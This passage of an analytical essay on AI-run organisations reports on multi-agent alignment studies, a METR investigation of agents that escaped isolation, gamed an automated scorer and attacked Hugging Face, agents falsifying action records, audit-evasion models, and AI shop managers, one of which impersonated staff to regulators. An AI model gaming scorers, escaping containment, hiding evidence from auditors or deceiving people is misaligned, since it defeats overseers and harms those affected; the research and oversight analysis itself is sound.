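The onion contract suggests that a bad habit in a model can affect both the worker and the supervisor. A team can also behave badly even when the model behaves well alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with a single agent on 12 tasks in which making money conflicted with behaving well. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1.

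Ten of the tasks were for an imaginary consultancy. Each was based on conduct that an American federal agency had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. Some AI agents managed the work, some specialised in areas such as costs, and some did narrow jobs such as searching the web. They exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single AI agent was given a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its own proposal.

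Shen and colleagues scored business value on six criteria from consulting competitions, including whether the proposal addressed the client's problem and how much money it would save or make. They scored good behaviour on eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. Seven AI models from different providers marked the proposals from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged their marks.

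The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and coders approved one another's code. One was to build a news recommender that chose 50 articles from a collection to get as many views as possible, when false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. Shen and colleagues scored these tasks by running the software and counting views, false articles, costs and missed cases, so they needed no judges.

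On the consultancy tasks, the single AI agent scored 2.92 points higher than the teams for adherence to the constitution. Part of the difference arose because the single agent refused more often, and refusals received top marks for adherence. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. The teams did better on business value.

In one task, a bank wanted more profit from customers who often paid late or refinanced their loans. Many of these customers were poor or from minority communities. A single AI agent refused to target them and proposed clearer fees and financial education instead. It scored 7 for adherence and 2 for business value. A team of agents proposed concentrating on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to help the bank defend itself to regulators. The team scored 2.5 for adherence and 5.5 for business value.

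The human ratings matter more because AI judges can share errors. Shen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if they were carried out, without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the proposals averaged 0.38 for the teams and 0.72 for the single AI agent. The AI judges gave the same proposals averages of 0.42 and 0.85. The gap was smaller in the human ratings but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how much the raters would have agreed.

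The gap did not depend strongly on who reported to whom. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies, each with 3 to 16 AI agents. Some were hierarchies, some sent everything through a central agent, some were flat, and some had random connections. Hierarchies and centralised teams scored slightly lower on both business value and adherence.

### Narrow tasks and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the teams' records and found two main causes. When a manager splits up a task, each AI agent thinks about its own part and tends to lose any constraint that isn't in its instructions. In the consultancy, AI agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those working on financial projections or web searches mostly did their tasks without raising any. An AI agent working alone had to consider the whole request, and it always discussed the ethics.

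A team of AI agents built a news recommender for a client who wanted at least 5 million views and under 5% misinformation. One agent wrote a guide stating that the system should minimise misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that did the opposite, moving articles up the list if they seemed likely to be false. Of the 50 articles the team's system recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single AI agent. The team's list attracted 4.1 million views and the single agent's attracted 2.7 million, so neither met either target.

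The other cause was that objections had little effect. In the consultancy, some AI agents sent emails about ethical problems. Colleagues ignored these agents and then left them off later emails, so the final proposal came from the agents that had kept working. Others added a caveat to a harmful suggestion instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues connect this to training models to be helpful, because an AI agent seems to accommodate another agent's request much as it would a user's.

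Review did not catch these problems. In one run on the news task, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and sent it for approval to the AI agent in charge of ranking. That agent had already written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve. Shen and colleagues think such a review may be worse than none, because each AI agent can leave the problem to somebody else.

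### Do better models close the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table shows the teams' average score minus the single AI agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business value, Opus 4.1 | Business value, Opus 4.5 | Adherence or safety, Opus 4.1 | Adherence or safety, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
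| News recommender | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The safety gap nearly closed in two of the three settings. On the news task, Opus 4.5 was more careful both alone and in teams, so the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap, but the reasons were not reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored poorly for adherence even when working alone, and agents running on GPT-5-mini often failed to send their emails in the right format. When Shen and colleagues marked the proposals against OpenAI's behaviour specification, differences appeared in only some scenarios.

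*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that the problem is not going away, despite the results for Opus 4.5. The researchers tested five Claude models on new versions of the tasks. In the sepsis task, a project manager and eight coders had to write software that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. These targets were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

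A single AI agent mostly protected the patients, but teams often did not. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the software's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or from how the team did on a different task.

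Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. AI agents in a team were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe, and more likely to ignore any harm they noticed, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Companies often want AI agents to keep to their assigned tasks, but here that left nobody responsible for the patients.

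Several obvious remedies failed on the sepsis task. Group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Neither having AI agents review one another's work, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, nor telling coders to escalate safety concerns to the project manager closed the gap. The reliable remedy was for the project manager both to write a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file.

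The safety lead ran on the same model as the other agents. A copy can be a useful supervisor if the model behaves well alone and the trouble comes from dividing the work. But Claudius had been too generous when it worked alone, so there was little reason to expect Seymour Cash, another copy, to be strict.

### AI agents that organised themselves

Researchers assigned the roles in Shen's and Srinivasan's teams, but in July 2026 a much larger group of AI agents created its own organisation. OpenAI was running a computer-security test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents'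 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Many of the AI agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They worked together on ways to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

One AI agent became a central coordinator. It reasoned that the group should build a way to delegate instead of handling everything itself, and during its active periods it sent about 10% of all the assignments posted on the board. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents acted as recruiters, pressing agents to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the group useful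 information.

The group also developed controls, using words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to manage shared equipment and avoid disrupting one another, although this sometimes broke down into conflict. A veto in a company is supposed to protect the owners, but here it protected a project that OpenAI had not approved and would have stopped. The AI agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for several hours quickly joined in. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help their peers. If the retailer's AI reviewer had the same inclination, it might help the AI buyer get a bad order through.

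This setting was unusual, so it is weak evidence of how often AI agents in an ordinary company would do the same. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

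### What makes an AI reviewer informative

The investigators themselves needed AI reviewers because of the volume of evidence. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. The team spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on having AI systems read it all, and still could not be sure those systems were reporting honestly.

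At least one reviewer was the same model as the agents it reviewed. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for transcripts in which AI agents had falsified records of their own actions. It found 96, but the investigators knew of others it had missed, including one from the AI agent that had started the board. They attribute the misses to the complexity of the evidence, not to sympathy between copies, but using a different model would have removed one source of doubt. The research on AI judges suggests that changing the supplier may not remove much more, so a company would do better to measure how often the reviewer misses its AI workers' mistakes. It could collect real mistakes by those workers, slip them into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

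Separate information may matter more, because even an identical model can reach a different conclusion from different facts. The reviewer must be able to trust those facts, which is difficult if the AI agent under review can edit its own records. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* reports on an October 2026 working paper by the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden, who model random audits of an AI agent that can hide what it did. In their model, more frequent audits deter some violations but give agents that still commit them more reason to hide them. Infrequent audits deter all violations only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't know in advance which actions will be audited, and the penalty is large enough.

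In a simplified version of Gans and Holden's result, an AI agent gains 10 points towards its objective from breaking a rule and loses 1,000 if an audit finds out. If 2% of actions are audited and the evidence always survives, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 points, which is more than the agent gains. If the agent can destroy the evidence 95% of the time, the expected loss falls to 1 point, and the agent comes out ahead by breaking the rule. The result is theoretical, and real AI agents may not weigh up penalties like this. But it gives the toy retailer a good reason to have its reviewer read the supplier's invoice and the warehouse count as well as the AI buyer's account of them. Gans and Holden also suggest giving AI agents credit for recognising that a task cannot be completed safely, which agents with impossible tasks might have chosen to do.

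A group of AI agents can make the wrong decision even when its members together have the facts needed to make the right one. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to just one agent each favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An AI reviewer with a decisive piece of information may therefore fail to mention it, or give way to the majority. One way to avoid this is for the reviewer to record its verdict before it sees the others' opinions.

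A reviewer that can only advise is easy to ignore, as the objectors in the consultancy found. But the power to block is not always enough. In Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, coders could not finish work until the reviewer approved it, and the teams still fell short. A reviewer can correctly approve each of eight modules that together form an unsafe system. The safety lead, by contrast, had authority over the whole system and could repair it.

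Other AI agents must also recognise the reviewer's authority. During a vote in Project Vend to choose a name for the AI chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name. Claudius then announced that a member of staff called Mihir had won election as the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to put Seymour Cash back in charge. The toy retailer could avoid this by having its payment software refuse any order over £50,000 without the reviewer's approval, whoever the AI buyer believed was in charge.

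A safety lead that can rewrite anything both manages and controls the same decisions, which Fama and Jensen's separation of the two roles is meant to prevent. This arrangement works well if the model is careful when it can see the whole problem, but if the model has a bad habit, the safety lead can spread it to every part of the system.

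## What people still do in businesses run by AI

After Project Vend, Andon Labs opened a shop on a public street in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm in April 2026, each with an AI agent in charge of human staff. *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backed the company, gives its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide a mirage. So far, both businesses have needed people for more than manual tasks such as stacking shelves and pouring coffee.

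### A shop with an AI manager

The founders of Andon Labs, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, for $7,500 a month. They put $100,000 in a bank account, gave a debit card to Luna, an AI agent that first ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. Luna did much of the remaining work, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

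The shop's home page advertises Andon Market as a boutique for people who want to slow down. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) describes how Luna picked the books, candles, prints and games, designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Luna also advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that Luna turned down students of computer science and physics because they had no retail experience. Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI, on the grounds that telling them would confuse them and put off good ones. It hired three people and paid $24 an hour to the one it considered most experienced and $22 to the others.

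Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as effectively the shop's chief executive, which seems fair for decisions like these. The shop's website wrongly calls Luna the "Owner". Andon Labs owns the shop through a subsidiary, so it bears the losses and would keep any profit.

Andon Labs also obtained the permits, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. The company formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and if Luna cancels a shift, people decide what the workers should get. A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. The staff do the physical work, such as opening the shop, filling the shelves and watching for shoplifters.

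Some of Luna's early mistakes were harmless. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare 999 on sale, and it tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan. Others made the shop hard to run. In April, it muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days.

In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something. Customers had to talk to Luna by telephone, but Luna was offline, and the employee wasn't allowed to take cash or a card. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and their mugs arrived broken.

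The founders share the blame for this because they had left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna, and every sale therefore went through one AI agent. Unlike the workers in Garicano's model, the employee had to refer even easy problems, such as selling a mug, to the manager. A rule letting staff take payment whenever Luna was offline would have solved the problem.

### Sales and losses

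Luna predicted a profit within three months, though the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By late April the shop had lost about $13,000. After about five months, its sales totalled roughly $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), and its remaining balance was $61,186, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Those sales averaged about $130 a day, and Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even.

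The shop probably lost more than the $39,000 drop in its bank balance, because Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills separately. The account started with $100,000, took in about $20,000 and ended with about $61,000, so about $59,000 went out. Five months' rent cost $37,500, and running Luna cost about $20,000 in fees to Anthropic. If both had come out of the account, only about $1,500 would have been left for five months of wages, all the stock and the painters. If Andon Labs paid the Anthropic fees separately, adding them to the drop in the balance gives a loss of about $59,000.

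Luna is plainly responsible for some of this. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, and it kept ordering candles. But no human manager ran a similar shop nearby with the same budget, and a human might also have lost money on that street. Felix Johnson, who works at the shop, says in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that "we're not pushing sales". Publicity also makes the shop harder to compare with others, since some customers came only because they had heard about the AI. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. If he is right, a loss of $59,000 might be money well spent for Andon Labs, but it would be weak evidence about whether AI can run a shop.

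### How an employee came to be dismissed

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, and that this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. The conversation records quoted in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* show a more complicated division of labour:

1. When asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to shorter hours or dismissal.
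2. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone on a Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused each incident. On one occasion the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that there was no need to rush, and the employee clocked in at 11:08.
3. Luna had lost track of its handbook. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".
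4. Luna found the handbook and proposed a documented verbal warning. It did not think dismissal was justified yet, because it had no earlier formal step on file.
5. Andon Labs told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna then concluded that warnings had not worked, and recommended parting ways.
6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

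In Fama and Jensen's terms, Luna helped to initiate the decision, and people ratified and implemented it. But Andon Labs raised the question and supplied the fact that changed Luna's answer. Luna had recommended a warning when it had only its own rules and file. It is more accurate to say that Andon Labs dismissed the employee after consulting Luna.

Reports conflict about the warnings. The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* state that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, but Luna's message mentions no formal step on file. People may have held the formal conversations, in which case Luna did less of the managing than the announcement implies. Or Luna may have held them and lost the record, which would make it an unreliable source of evidence if the employee challenged the dismissal. A remaining employee confirmed the dismissal to a reporter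 for Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*.

Petersson thought that a human manager would have fired this employee much earlier. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The replay seems to test what a model concludes once someone has raised the subject, and is less informative about whether the model would raise it unprompted, which Luna failed to do. In July, after Andon Labs had moved Luna to the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

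Luna could be strict about immediate problems. Once, the employee who was later dismissed sent a message about leaving the shop in the middle of a shift. Luna told them to come straight back, and when the door camera showed an empty shop, it logged the incident for "the Board". Luna could spot an empty shop from a single picture, but to notice chronic lateness it had to add up separate incidents. Its leniency was therefore probably due more to its memory than to its friendliness, although it was also too friendly.

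Fixing this failure wouldn't require a human manager. A time clock could count late arrivals and send Luna the relevant page of the handbook after the third one. Someone would still have to decide whether a bad bus service or a sick child was a good excuse, and whether to trust Luna with that judgment.

Petersson warned that, as models improve, developers are increasingly training them to be ruthless and follow goals, and he has cited tests in which more ruthless models earned more. An owner who chooses a model by its profits might get a manager much less forgiving than Luna. Human review of dismissals would then matter more than it did here, where the reviewers had wanted Luna to be firmer.

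### The café that stopped ordering pastries

Andon Labs says Mona, the AI agent that manages its Stockholm café, did even more than Luna. It says Mona secured the permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and hired the baristas (Euronews, 2026). The baristas make and serve the coffee. AP (2026) reported in May that Mona ran on Google's Gemini.

In the café's first two weeks, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This was worse than buying too many candles, because Mona used people's names without their agreement when the authorities needed to know who they were dealing with. It also makes the claim that Mona secured the permits less impressive.

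According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona also bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually displayed such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They had the kind of specific information that Fama and Jensen describe, but Mona got it only after placing the order.

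The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks. But by November it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

One likely reason is that there was almost nothing to eat. Over the summer, Mona stopped ordering any fresh food after pastries went unsold. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that by November the only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Rubel Ali, a barista, said office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out. By then Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the café still had no pastries.

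An invented example shows what is wrong with Mona's reasoning. Suppose the café buys 20 buns a day for 10 kronor each and sells 14 of them for 35 kronor each. It spends 200 kronor and takes in 490, so it makes 290 kronor even after paying 60 for the six unsold buns. If Mona cancels the order, it avoids the waste but loses the 290 kronor profit, as well as any coffee sales that came with the buns.

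This was a failure of monitoring. The accounts show unsold buns but not customers who leave without buying anything. Ali could see them leaving, and a café owner at the counter would probably have ordered more buns within the week. Andon Labs may have let the mistake continue to find out what Mona would do, which is reasonable in an experiment but would be strange in an ordinary café.

Petersson describes the company's approach as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). That description is fairly accurate for the pastries, but not for the dismissal in San Francisco, where people made the final decision.

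### Buying companies for an AI chief executive

Luna and Mona started businesses from nothing, which is hard for anyone. Skyfall AI instead planned to buy an existing company and put an AI chief executive in charge. In November 2026 it claimed to be running three acquired businesses. Without independent results, this claim is weak evidence that the AI runs them well, or even that it makes the important decisions.

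An acquired business could be a better test than a new shop because its results can be compared with those from before the purchase. Suppose Skyfall bought a firm that made a profit of $200,000 in the year before the purchase and $230,000 in the year after. An outsider could ask whether rivals' profits rose by as much, whether the old managers stayed, and how often they overruled the AI. If the managers stayed, they might deserve most of the credit, since they would know the customers and suppliers and could quietly correct the AI's mistakes, as Mona's baristas tried to do.

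Some functions would stay with people even if the AI performed very well. Skyfall plans to buy the business that its AI chief executive would run, so the AI would not choose its own owner. Whoever controls Skyfall could also sell the business or replace the AI.

### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

By far the most valuable work in these cases is AI research at the companies that make the models. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how much of this research AI systems now do.

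In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to a level Anthropic labels AL4, at which Claude still works under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

This is an obvious weakness, given the evidence that AI judges make similar mistakes. Anthropic's models might count too much work as leading, especially when the work is Claude's. The increase since February is more reliable than the level if the bias was the same in both months. It would be useful for researchers to rate a sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings.

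Even if accurate, the 26% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not its share of the control. Suppose Claude leads 26 of a month's 100 research projects. If people choose all 100, they still decide where the company is going. But if Claude led only one project, and that project was choosing the next 100, it would have a great deal of influence with a score of only 1%.

People still set the research priorities at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* announced that OpenAI had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

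People also often step in to help AI agents finish tasks. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. That figure covers only successful tasks, so fewer than half of all attempts at tasks of this length succeeded without help. If the agents attempted 100 tasks and succeeded at 60, for example, fewer than 30 of the 100 succeeded unaided. An intervention could be a one-line hint or an afternoon's work, so a count of interventions doesn't show how much human time the tasks still took.

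The two companies' figures can't be compared directly, because one is a share of the research and the other a share of successful tasks. Both companies reported on themselves, and both benefit if investors and customers think their models are capable. OpenAI's admission about interventions is therefore more credible, because it makes the achievement look smaller.

### Who did what, and why

The table compares these cases by board and executive function. It leaves out Skyfall, whose own claim has too little detail to break down by function.

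| Function | Andon Market | Stockholm café | AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Andon Labs asked for a profitable shop; Luna chose what kind | Andon Labs leased a café; Mona designed the menu | People set OpenAI's research priorities |
| Coordinating | Luna, with schedules and messages; people helped fix some of its mistakes | Mona, with suppliers and staff | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's work, under supervision |
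| Approving | Luna for stock, prices and hiring; people for the dismissal | Mona for stock and hiring | People direct OpenAI's "research intern" |
| Monitoring | Luna watched the staff; software and people watched Luna | Mona noticed waste; baristas noticed customers leaving | People supervise, though Claude models rated the work at Anthropic |
| Correcting or replacing | People prompted Luna and changed its model | Andon Labs changed Mona's model | People intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful 4–8 hour tasks |
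| Answering to others | Andon Labs, as tenant and employer | Andon Labs, as tenant; Mona also wrote to regulators | The companies |
| Owning the proceeds | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | The companies and their investors |

AI took on the largest role in coordinating work and approving everyday purchases. People kept most of the power to correct or replace the AI, including the power to change its model, which is the closest these businesses come to appointing a new chief executive. Luna kept its name through at least two model changes.

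People kept some tasks because the AI did them badly. They reminded Luna of its rules, helped sort out its schedules and, at OpenAI, fixed research tasks that had gone wrong. Etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the staff watched for this themselves. Better models or better software could take over much of this work. People also did the physical work, since neither Luna nor Mona could lift a box, and they may keep doing it for longer. Petersson expects physical labour to be the bottleneck for AI businesses.

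Other tasks stayed with people because of the law. Luna could not be the tenant or the employer in its own name, and a better model would not change this. Employment law gives Andon Labs two reasons to watch Luna: Luna gets the rules wrong, and Andon Labs is responsible if it does. Andon Labs obtained the San Francisco permits itself, but this may have been for convenience, since it says that Mona secured the permits in Stockholm.

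People kept the remaining tasks by choice. Luna was technically able to send the dismissal message itself, but Andon Labs had promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone. Andon Labs also chose the goal of making a profit, and could have asked Luna to serve the neighbourhood instead. OpenAI's control over its research priorities looks like a choice too, though it may also reflect doubts about how well an AI system would set them. Such choices are the easiest to reverse, and Andon Labs added "For now" to its promise about livelihoods.

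## Human review when AI makes thousands of decisions a day

Andon Labs can easily keep its promise about livelihoods, because a shop with three employees rarely dismisses anyone. Suppose instead that a toy retailer with 400 shops has AI agents that make 5,000 decisions a day about prices, refunds, orders and staff rotas. Having a person look at all of them would be much harder. People can approve the decisions in advance or monitor them afterwards. If reviewers are short of time, requiring approval delays decisions, while monitoring lets some take effect without anyone checking them.

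### How much two reviewers can cover

Coverage is the share of decisions that reviewers have time to check:

coverage = reviewer minutes ÷ (decisions × minutes per review).

Two employees who each review for six hours a day have 720 minutes between them. If a proper review takes three minutes, they can check 240 of the day's 5,000 decisions, or 4.8%. The retailer would need about 42 reviewers to check them all.

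Reviewers also overlook some of the errors in front of them. Call the number of decisions *N*, the share that are wrong *p*, and the share of errors that a reviewer notices when checking them the detection rate. If the reviewers pick decisions at random, then on average

missed errors = *N* × *p* × (1 − coverage × detection rate).

If 1% of decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the decisions they check, about 48 of the day's 50 errors get through (5,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.048 × 0.8)). Better reviewers would hardly help, because even perfect detection would leave nearly 48. A manager's span of control depends on how often workers ask for help, but these reviewers have to find problems that nobody has raised.

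### Choosing what to check

The retailer could get more from the same 720 minutes by checking the riskiest decisions first. A simple measure of risk is expected loss, which is the chance that a decision is wrong multiplied by what the error would cost. This is 75p for a £15 refund with a 5% chance of being wrong, and £400 for a £40,000 order with a 1% chance of being a complete waste. If a reviewer costs £30 an hour, a three-minute check costs £1.50, so it is well worth checking the order but not the refund.

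*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses similar reasoning to work out when a full check saves time overall. In its example, checking every line of a brief on company accounts takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore saves time if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error.

Suppose the retailer's reviewers start with the 100 riskiest decisions, which takes 300 minutes. They have 420 minutes left, enough for 140 random checks on the other 4,900. If 20 of the day's 50 errors are among the 100 riskiest decisions, the reviewers catch 16 of them, plus an average of slightly less than one a day from the random checks. In total, they catch about 17 errors instead of two.

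This works only if someone can recognise risk beforehand. Software can easily pick out a large order, a new supplier or an irreversible action, but some errors look routine. A series of small discounts that happens to leave out customers in poorer postcodes would probably never reach the top 100. If the ranking were no better than chance, the 100 decisions would contain about one error, and the reviewers would be back to catching two a day.

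The random checks show whether the ranking is missing many errors, but they take time. If 30 of the other 4,900 decisions are wrong each day, the reviewers will find no errors in their random checks on about half of all days. Over 20 days they will check 2,800 of these decisions and find about 14 errors, which is enough for a rough estimate.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food-assistance payments, also supports checking some cases that look fine. When reviewers saw only the cases that AI had flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors, even if the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect. When reviewers also did some ordinary checks, 27 reached it. The gap remained because the AI could not detect some kinds of error at all.

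### How well people check AI's work

A detection rate of 80% may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in them. If the retailer hired all 42 reviewers and they looked at everything but caught only 30% of the errors, 35 of the 50 would still get through.

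Doubts about human review predate AI agents. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green questioned whether people can do the job such policies give them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites Green's paper alongside a 1997 paper on the misuse of automation.

Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7%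 of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A fairly reliable AI system may create similar trust without anyone intending it. At a 1% error rate, the retailer's reviewers would see about 99 good decisions for every bad one, so they would have good reason to expect the next one to be good.

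*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested whether clinicians do better when an AI system withholds some of its predictions. On cases that the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time when working alone, 50% when they saw the AI's prediction, and 55% when the AI withheld some predictions. The ranges of uncertainty were wide, and withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more conditions that patients had (false negatives).

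How much people defer to AI also depends on who they are and how much effort it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched from their own answer to an AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, while cadets at West Point, the American military academy, did so in 3.9%.

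There is also evidence that some experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and when other studies with experts and realistic tasks did find bias, the evidence was much weaker. The radiologists are an exception, since they were experts doing something close to their job. The retailer's reviewers would know about toys and care about the outcome, which should help, but they would also spend all day checking decisions that are nearly always right.

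A company can organise reviews to reduce these problems, for example by making sure that rejecting an order takes no more clicks than approving it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, sharing long reviews among several people, and not letting anyone review output they would benefit from. By that last rule, a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on sales shouldn't approve the AI buyer's orders.

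### Approving the actions of AI agents

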